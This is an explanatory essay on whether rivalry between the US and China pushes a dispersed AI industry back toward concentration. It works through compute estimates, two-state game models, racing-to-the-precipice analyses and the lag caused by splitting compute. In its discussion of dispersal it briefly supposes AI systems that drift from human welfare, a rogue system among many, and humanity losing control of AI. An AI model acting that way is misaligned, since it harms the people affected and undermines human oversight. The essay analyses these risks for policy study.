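# How rivalry between states can push a dispersed AI industry back toward concentration, and what compute agreements could do about it

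## What does it mean to disperse an AI industry?

To disperse an AI industry is to spread a country's most advanced AI capability across many independent organisations, through law, policy or market structure. Re-concentration is the later return of that capability to a few firms or to one state-led project. People who favour dispersal mostly fear what a single firm or agency could do with a decisive lead in AI. Staying dispersed may be hard, however, if a foreign rival keeps its computing power together and seems about to pull ahead, because a government that fears falling behind has reasons to merge, subsidise or nationalise its own developers. No state is known to have deliberately dispersed a frontier AI industry, so the evidence on what would happen comes from formal models, comparable industries and current policy.

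### Compute, training runs and frontier developers

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Analysts measure it in chips or in arithmetic operations, called FLOP. A training run produces an AI model. It is a single computation in which thousands of chips process a large body of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it uses. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips could instead carry out ten runs of a tenth that size in the same time. A frontier developer is an organisation that can train models near the best that exist.

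Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it measures only arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the newer H200, but it is arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model for users.

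Developers need compute to test ideas, train models and serve customers, so a developer short of chips has to do less of all three. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research ideas spread through papers and staff who change jobs, but the owner of a chip controls where it is kept and can stop renting it out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips, at a time when Washington was tightening rules on renting data centre capacity to Chinese companies.

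The number of chips a developer has does not fully determine how capable its AI is. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Clever engineering can make up for part of a chip shortage, but whoever controls the chips still controls how large the shortage is.

### Market share, compute and government control

"Concentration" can refer to market share, compute, or a government's control over developers. Each can change without the others, and a policy aimed at one may not affect the rest.

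China's share of the AI industry depends on the measure. At one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made all of the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from many companies (Fortune, 2026). Yet Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenRouter is also only one part of the market, and China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

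Compute can become more concentrated even when the number of AI developers stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers" that run the largest fleets of data centres, raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The same five American frontier developers were active throughout that period. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the concentration occurred among the companies that rent it to them.

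A government can increase its control over AI developers without any of them merging. Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, is already partly state-owned. WireScreen (2026), a data vendor that reads Chinese corporate filings, traced 18.1% of its Chinese operating company to government bodies. A stake of that size does not establish control. But a state could enlarge such stakes in every developer until they all answered to the same owner, even though each firm kept its own chips and customers.

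### Ways to disperse

A government that wanted more independent developers, or less power in each, has several instruments.

- Break-ups and merger bans work on ownership. A court or legislature orders a company to sell its AI laboratory or its cloud business, or forbids developers to buy one another. The wording matters: SpaceX's purchase of the developer xAI joined it to a rocket company, and a ban on mergers between developers would not have stopped that.
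- A per-developer cap limits the compute that any one organisation may control.
- Public compute lowers the cost of entry. The state pays for a large cluster and allots time on it to universities and small firms. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues for something close to this, a research commons with enough resources to compete. A state that owns the cluster also gains a hold over everyone who depends on it.
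- Open-weight release means publishing a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. This spreads use very widely. It does not spread the ability to train the next model, which still takes the chips.
- Rules that separate training from services would let a company train frontier models or sell products built on them, but not both. Many firms could then license the same model on equal terms. The trainer remains a single point of control, so the rule disperses the market more than the capability.

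The per-developer cap looks the most direct of these, but its effect depends on what "control" means. Suppose the cap had been one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it covered ownership, it would have applied to Google, which owned about five million, but not to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent. If it covered use, Epoch AI's central estimates would put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic over the cap and Meta's laboratory 4,000 under it, though the estimate for Meta ranges from about 600,000 to 1.6 million. A legislator would have to define control first and then find much better data.

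### The case for dispersal and the case against

The main reason to disperse an AI industry is to prevent one firm or government from gaining decisive power. If a single project built AI far beyond anyone else's, every other company, country and citizen would depend on the goodwill of the people running it. That dependence would be a loss of freedom even if the goodwill were real.

The goodwill may not last either. People and organisations behave well partly because others reward good conduct and punish bad conduct. Customers can leave, courts can impose fines, and voters can turn governments out. An actor with enough power escapes these pressures. Subordinates stop bringing it bad news, and the top posts attract people who want power for its own sake. The project would also have little incentive to share its power later, since keeping it would leave all its options open. Several rival projects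 would restore some of this pressure. They would compete to sell AI services, which would strengthen everybody else, and they could act together against one that misbehaved. But a small number of projects might collude, which would reduce the benefit of moving from one project to three.

The main argument against dispersal is that many developers are harder to coordinate on safety. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, every developer has to meet the safety standard. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of a disastrous lapse in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%; with fifty, it is about 64%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a developer with a tenth of the compute is as dangerous as one with all of it, which probably overstates the risk of dispersal. But adding developers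 still raises the risk if some dangerous capabilities need only modest compute.

Even if most AI systems start out with aims that suit people, competition may over time favour those that spend no effort on human welfare. The AI researcher Beren discusses this common worry in an essay comparing a future with one dominant AI to a future with many. Beren replies that humanity gets only one attempt at making a single dominant system safe, whereas a flawed early system among many of roughly equal power does limited harm, and its successors can be better. A rogue system among many can be contained as long as attack is not much easier than defence.

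Whether an industry stays dispersed therefore depends a good deal on how fast a lead compounds. If AI systems can improve themselves, and the leader doubles its capability in far less time than the next developer is behind, an industry that starts out dispersed will not stay that way. Beren leans weakly against self-improvement being this fast, because training a successor takes three to six months and returns to extra research effort seem to diminish, but acknowledges a lot of uncertainty.

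The safety objection also applies more strongly to some forms of dispersal than to others. Open release permanently gives an unknown number of parties access to a model, because nobody can recall published weights, while a ban on mergers among five developers gives no new parties access. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and rejects unconditional openness for this sort of reason, but objects equally to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. Advocates of a single project cite the same dangers as a reason to concentrate development.

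### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States has five frontier developers by the most common count. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reaches the same number by asking who has been able to spend the billions of dollars that a cutting-edge model now costs, and judges that only OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates the compute that each of the five used in December 2025:

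| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

No developer in the table has a dominant share of compute. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15%, and the five developers' combined share at probably under half. Ownership is more concentrated, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. Owners also rent compute to their competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

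These figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the chip company Broadcom shipped some 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is more computing power than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

The number of frontier developers in China depends on how far behind the best models a developer can be and still count. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* names six of the most notable companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Tencent and Xiaomi could also count. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also publishes on AI risk, puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and Tom's Hardware suggests that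 the gap may be widening to nine. China has at least six frontier developers, more than the United States, if a lag of that length is allowed, and none if it isn't.

Estimates of China's compute vary because they measure different things. The 5% figure covers chips that Chinese companies bought openly. Epoch AI also tracks where chips end up, and finds that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has gone to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents when every route is counted, more than an eighth of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented capacity abroad makes up about 1,026,000 of that, Chinese-made chips 904,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 452,000. The rented and smuggled amounts are the least certain, and together they make up more than half of the total.

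This compute is spread across several companies. Start-ups rent from the clouds of Alibaba and ByteDance, as Epoch AI found in the job postings, and increasingly build their own data centres. Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, owns a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Another site in the region holds about 123,000, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance as the possible owner and user. DeepSeek is reportedly planning its own site there of roughly one gigawatt, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. So China's AI industry, the rival that worries American policymakers, is itself fairly dispersed at present, at least in its companies and its chips. It is harder to tell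 from share registers and satellite images how far the Chinese state could direct all these companies at once.

Neither arrangement came from a policy of dispersal. The five American companies are the ones that could raise the money. The Chinese field grew out of large internet firms and well-funded start-ups, all working with scarce chips. An acquisition, a bankruptcy or a change in who can obtain chips could reduce the number of companies in either group without any government reversing a policy.

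## How does rivalry between states create pressure to concentrate?

Suppose a government dispersed its AI industry on purpose. The argument that foreign rivalry would undo the policy has five steps:

1. A country's AI is more capable if a few organisations hold its compute than if many organisations share the same amount.
2. The rival state does not disperse its own industry.
3. A lead in AI brings security or economic gains, and a lag brings losses.
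4. Governments act on their position relative to rivals as well as on how their own citizens are doing.
5. So a government that has dispersed its industry will re-concentrate it.

The first four steps are empirical premises, and any of them could be false. The fifth is the conclusion, and it doesn't quite follow from them. A government might accept a weaker position abroad to keep what dispersal protects at home, and how much weakness it should accept is partly a question of values. It could also respond to a rival's lead in another way, such as restricting the rival's supply of chips.

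The premise about concentrated compute depends on how much capability a country loses by splitting it, which the next section estimates. The premise about the rival looks doubtful now, since at least six Chinese companies develop advanced models. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence, nevertheless describes China's AI enterprise as more centrally controlled than America's. Mueller's paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the policy institute RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Graylin, in the Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, sees Chinese laboratories competing fiercely with one another just to survive. Graylin points out that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before January 2025,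 but accepts that the Chinese state can still direct these firms when it thinks critical interests are at stake.

A government's power to direct its country's AI firms may matter more than how many firms there are today. The American and Chinese governments could each fear a merger in the other country that hasn't happened.

There is better evidence that governments act out of concern for their position relative to rivals. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists export controls and investment restrictions that successive American administrations have used both to promote domestic technology and to hold back competitors, and cites similar initiatives in China and the European Union. None of these measures merged one developer with another, so they are much stronger evidence for the fourth step than for the fifth.

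### A two-state game

A simple game with arbitrary numbers illustrates when the argument works. Two states choose at the same time whether to disperse or concentrate their AI industries. Dispersal is worth v at home, because no firm or agency can dominate the country. If both states concentrate, each gets 0, because neither has a lead or the domestic benefit. If only one concentrates, it gains g, while the other keeps v but loses l by falling behind.

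| Own choice | Rival's choice | Own payoff | v = 2, g = 3, l = 3 | v = 2, g = 1, l = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse | Disperse | v | 2 | 2 |
| Concentrate | Disperse | g | 3 | 1 |
| Disperse | Concentrate | v − l | −1 | −1 |
| Concentrate | Concentrate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When g is 3, a state does better by concentrating, whether its rival concentrates or disperses. It gets 3 instead of 2 if the rival disperses, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival concentrates. Both states therefore concentrate and get 0, although each would get 2 if both dispersed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

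Promises alone don't work in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still gain by breaking its own. An agreement therefore needs enforcement. Breaking it raises a state's payoff by 1, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty for each one caught must be more than 2. A limit on compute could also change the payoffs directly by reducing what a state gains from concentrating when its rival does not.

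When g is 1, a state that is sure its rival will disperse prefers to disperse too, since 2 is better than 1. A state that expects its rival to concentrate will still concentrate, since 0 is better than −1. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together but only hares alone. It is stable for both states to disperse or for both to concentrate, and which happens depends on how much they trust each other. If p is the chance that the rival disperses, dispersing yields 2p − (1 − p) on average and concentrating yields p, so a state disperses when p is above one half. If l were 6 instead of 3, p would have to be above 80%. The states therefore mainly need reassurance, such as open accounts of who holds which chips. Penalties matter less because neither state wants to concentrate if it trusts the other to disperse.

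Reassurance can still fail if the two states value things differently. A state whose g is 1 may face a rival whose g is 3, and no amount of openness will make that rival disperse its AI industry.

In this game, a state gains by re-concentrating only if the loss from falling behind, l, is greater than the domestic value of dispersal. If l were 1, a state that dispersed alone would get 1, compared with 0 if it matched its rival, so it would stay dispersed even against a concentrated rival.

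Writers on AI disagree about which game-theory model fits the rivalry between the United States and China, though they usually have a choice between speed and restraint in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the claim that each country would prefer to build advanced AI whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage. If it did, they argue, racing towards it would raise the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. States that put survival first should then prefer joint restraint, so the problem is whether they can trust each other. Dispersing the AI industry is meant to prevent a similar harm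 to democracy.

Graylin treats commercial competition as a stag hunt and national security as a prisoner's dilemma, both played over many rounds. But the shared prize in Graylin's stag hunt is a superintelligence that the two countries pursue together, and they could cooperate on that while each kept its AI in a single national project.

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise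 finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so writers mostly choose a game based on what they already believe about the value of being first.

Repetition could sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state disperses until the other concentrates, and then concentrates for good. A state that breaks this arrangement gets 3 once and 0 afterwards, while a state that keeps it gets 2 in every round. With these payoffs, a state does at least as well by keeping the arrangement if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Graylin relies on this sort of reasoning, since each country can watch what the other does and respond. But the result depends heavily on how long a lead lasts, because if the first breach wins a permanent lead, there are no later rounds in which to punish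 it.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Fear of rivals can also make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

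A team that succeeds gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. If one team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score, so the higher the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with recklessness.

The simplest version has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, so all of them choose the same s. A team that trims its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Beating another team is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now bears an extra risk of x. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

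s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity lower the level of safety, and a wider range of skill raises it. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when everybody's capability is public. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at full enmity:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
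|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every case, the outcome is safest when the teams' capabilities are unknown, which surprised the modellers. When capabilities are public, the leader can be careful only if it is well ahead of the runner-up, and with more teams the top two tend to be closer together. Halving enmity also has a large effect, cutting the 60% in the table to 20%.

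Extra teams reduce the danger in one situation, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. A strong team can then be careful and still have a good chance of winning, so a reckless team is likely to win only if every team is weak, which happens less often with five teams than with two.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations. At face value, this is a safety argument for concentration even without a foreign rival. But the teams in the model don't share a fixed stock of compute. A fifth team can join with the same range of capability as the other four without weakening them, whereas a government that splits one large developer into five makes each part weaker than the original. The model also counts any working AI as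 a full success for its owner, so it leaves out the main reason to disperse the industry, which is to limit the power that one owner could gain over everyone else.

### What states know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states and makes the winner less certain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. In the new model, a state that leads by d after subtracting safety effort wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance when m is 2 and more than 99% when m is 10.

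A race is usually more dangerous when its outcome depends less on luck, because a state can then greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps little, and both states are careful.

Learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk. States have less reason to compete if they discover a wide gap between them, but they may abandon safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer when it was lower. The earlier model also found public information riskier at high enmity, but it assumed perfect decisiveness.

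Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the model's terms, the United States believed it was weak and took risks it would have avoided with better information.

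The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, even though it had found out that it was ahead. A false estimate may be enough to start a national effort, which may then continue after the estimate is corrected. Similarly, a government that merged its AI developers because of a mistaken intelligence report might not split them again after discovering the mistake. Such a mistake is plausible because estimates of China's compute are so uncertain.

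The atomic bomb illustrates how a change in decisiveness can increase pressure for a national project. Around 1939, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and had a clearer idea of how long it would take to build. American spending on the Manhattan Project, the secret national programme that built the bomb, reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944. If AI follows this pattern, pressure for a national project will increase as the remaining steps to advanced AI become clearer. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't show how often states behave this way.

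### Why competing teams are a poor guide to competing states

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race between teams, but in a contest between countries it is unclear whether a team is a country or a developer. With five American frontier developers and six Chinese ones, there could be two teams or 11. Merging the American developers into one would reduce the 11 teams to seven, but it might also convince the Chinese government that a race had begun, which would increase the enmity between teams. The total risk could therefore rise or fall.

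Developers in one country also share a government. If competition leads them to neglect safety, the government can impose the same standard on all of them and punish those that ignore it. A country with a competent and willing regulator could therefore have many developers without the domestic race to the bottom that the model predicts. But no authority can impose a standard on both the United States and China, and a government worried about a foreign rival may not want to slow its own companies down. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for looser safeguards if competitors loosen theirs.

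States can also change their capability, but both models fix it at the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that technology races are too brief for a state to greatly increase its military budget, and they leave the choice of how much to spend to later work. But re-concentration is a decision to raise capability by pooling resources a country already has, which could happen faster than a budget grows. Abraham and colleagues similarly criticize *Racing to the Precipice* for not accounting for the incentives behind players' investments.

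States in second place do not always race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. A state with little chance of catching up might also gain nothing by merging its developers, even though it would feel the most threatened.

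These models are still useful for showing the direction of a change's effect, for example that hostility makes careful behaviour a greater disadvantage. A government can't use them to decide whether to have one developer or ten, because none of them includes a country that chooses how many developers to have.

### Would the first country to reach advanced AI keep its lead?

Much of the fear of falling behind comes from a belief in "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that rivals can never recover from it. Mueller lists the powers believers expect it to bring: attacks no one can defend against, immunity to a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the ability to manipulate other countries' politics. If any of these is realistic, l in the two-state game could be enormous, but a dispersed country might be able to accept second place if all of them are fanciful.

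The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection that nuclear weapons limit what a leader could gain by force. AGI would remove that limit only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right at once, including destroying hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and nobody could rehearse it. Better missile defence would lead rivals to deliver bombs in other ways, perhaps by smuggling them in.

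Economic growth also would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon notes that North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

This argument is strong for invasion but weaker for other kinds of loss. Fearon acknowledges that the first country to use AGI well in battle might seize marginal territory, and that AGI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A country can also lose export markets or influence over other governments while keeping its borders. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally don't have this protection. For the United States and China, Fearon's argument suggests that the worst outcomes are less likely, but a government could still consider the remaining losses large enough to justify a merger.

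Graylin doubts that a lead would last, because AI development has no finish line, rivals copy each advance, and America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Graylin puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 despite tighter export controls. Other recent estimates are six to nine months. Graylin also cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which soon matched the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. But both companies are American and have access to far more compute than any Chinese developer, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly a foreign rival could catch up.

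Graylin is more convincing on the delay between building a model and using it. The US military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and reports suggest that it planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A lead of a few months gives little advantage to an organisation that can take a year to adopt a new model. But the advantage would then go to the country that adopts AI fastest, and a government might decide that a single national project could speed up adoption better than a dozen companies.

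Model theft would also shorten a country's lead. Brundage expects other countries to stay close behind the United States by default, partly because AI companies can't yet keep skilled state hackers out. Countries that stole models would mainly lack the compute to adapt and run them. This weakens the case for concentration, because a country that splits its chips among many developers still has the same number of chips to run models on, though it may lose the ability to carry out the very largest training runs.

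Neither Fearon nor Graylin can rule out a lasting lead if AI improves itself quickly. The nuclear monopoly is a poor guide to that case because early bombs did not help their owner design better ones.

Governments may act before anyone knows whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on policy exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought being first brought a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Role-play is limited evidence of what a real cabinet would do, but these exercises suggest that belief in a decisive lead could be enough to start concentrating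 the industry again, even if that belief is false.

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states can't see one another's progress and assume the worst. Dispersal could add to the uncertainty. Private companies set their own timetables, and Kreps worries that this decentralisation makes governments' signals to each other less clear. A country with twenty developers might struggle to prove that none of them was secretly building something dangerous, and states in a stag hunt need that reassurance to cooperate.

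Governments could also try to make second place safer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that an all-out race is a serious danger to American security. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the two-state game, this strategy lowers l. If l falls below v, the country can remain dispersed even when its rival concentrates.

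Dispersal might even add to that resilience. To protect AI development from sabotage or missile attack, Mueller recommends redundancy and warns against single points of failure. A national project that held most of a country's compute would be such a point, and a frightened rival would have a strong reason to attack it.

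## How much ground does a country lose by splitting its computing power?

A rough estimate needs only two numbers: how many developers share a country's compute, and how fast frontier training compute is growing. Suppose two countries have the same amount of compute. One keeps all of it in a single project, and the other divides it equally among n developers. Everyone spends the same fraction on their largest training run, so each developer's largest run is 1/n the size of the project's. If compute grows g-fold a year in both countries, a developer matches the project's present run after L years, where

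g^L = n, so L = ln(n) / ln(g).

With four developers and fivefold growth, L is 0.86 years, or about 10 months. The project keeps growing in the meantime, so the developers stay 10 months behind.

Training methods also improve, so a given capability takes less compute each year. If it took a third as much each year, the combined effect with compute growth would equal a 15-fold yearly increase in compute, and the lag would fall to about 6 months. That rate of improvement is an assumption, and so is the claim that small developers improve their methods as fast as a large project does.

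Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The lag would be 12 months at fourfold growth and just over 9 months at sixfold. But the computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while, because developers can run them for longer or give them a larger share of the chips. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely.

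If training compute slowed to the growth rate of chip sales, four developers would trail by 18 months instead of 10. Slower growth makes the lag longer because a developer needs more time to reach the project's present size. The table gives the lag in months:

| Number of developers | Compute grows 5-fold | 5-fold, plus threefold efficiency | Compute grows 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold, plus threefold efficiency |
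|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

Real industries rarely split compute equally. The country's position depends on its largest developer, so n becomes 1 divided by that developer's share. OpenAI used about 28% of the five American frontier developers' combined compute in December 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year, OpenAI would trail a merger of all five by about 9 months, compared with 12 months if the five had equal shares.

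Developers can also rent chips from one another without merging. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A rental market lets an independent developer assemble enough chips for a very large training run, but it can also concentrate compute again. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years.

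### The break-even rule

A country with more compute than its rival loses less ground by splitting it. If it has k times as much, each of its n equal developers has k/n times the rival's total, and the lag becomes ln(n/k) / ln(g). The lag is zero when n equals k, so a country with six times its rival's compute can have six equal developers that each match the rival's total. With 12 developers, each would be about 5 months behind if compute grows fivefold a year.

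Estimates of k for the United States and China depend on which chips they count:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Where AI chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% (five largest owners) | just over 5% | 14 |
| Chinese access by every route | 72% | 14% (9%–24%) | 5 (3–8) |

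The supercomputer shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the estimates of where chips ended up and who owned them come from Epoch AI. The estimate for every route compares Epoch AI's American share with ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, out of about 20 million worldwide.

A ratio of 14 is too high because it leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding them brings the ratio down to about 7. On central estimates, the United States could split its compute equally among five to seven developers, and each would have as much as all of China.

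But this assumes that frontier developers can use all of a country's compute. The five American developers use less than half of American compute. Much of the rest is used to run cloud services for other customers or to select the posts and advertisements people see. If the Chinese government put all 2.8 million of China's H100-equivalents into one project, the project would have more compute than OpenAI, which has 1.74 million, and OpenAI would be about three and a half months behind at fivefold annual growth.

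China would have to shut down every other use of AI chips to do this, and foreign data centres would have to keep supplying more than a third of the total computing power through rentals. If China gave frontier AI the same share of its computing power as the United States does, roughly 43%, its national project would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is about as much as Anthropic has and less than OpenAI or Google DeepMind has.

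A merger could still help China considerably. By the formula, six equal Chinese developers that pooled their chips would gain about 13 months with fivefold annual growth, or about 8 months if the assumed efficiency gains are included. The American lead would shrink by months even though China had not obtained any new chips.

### How well do developers do with less compute?

The formula uses training compute to measure capability, but the two are only loosely related. OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, which refines a model after pre-training on a large body of data. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for teaching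 models to reason then let them cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because improving the new techniques took many experiments. A developer with a quarter of OpenAI's chips might have been able to train GPT-5 but not to develop the techniques used to train it. Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, once OpenAI had learned to apply the techniques to larger models.

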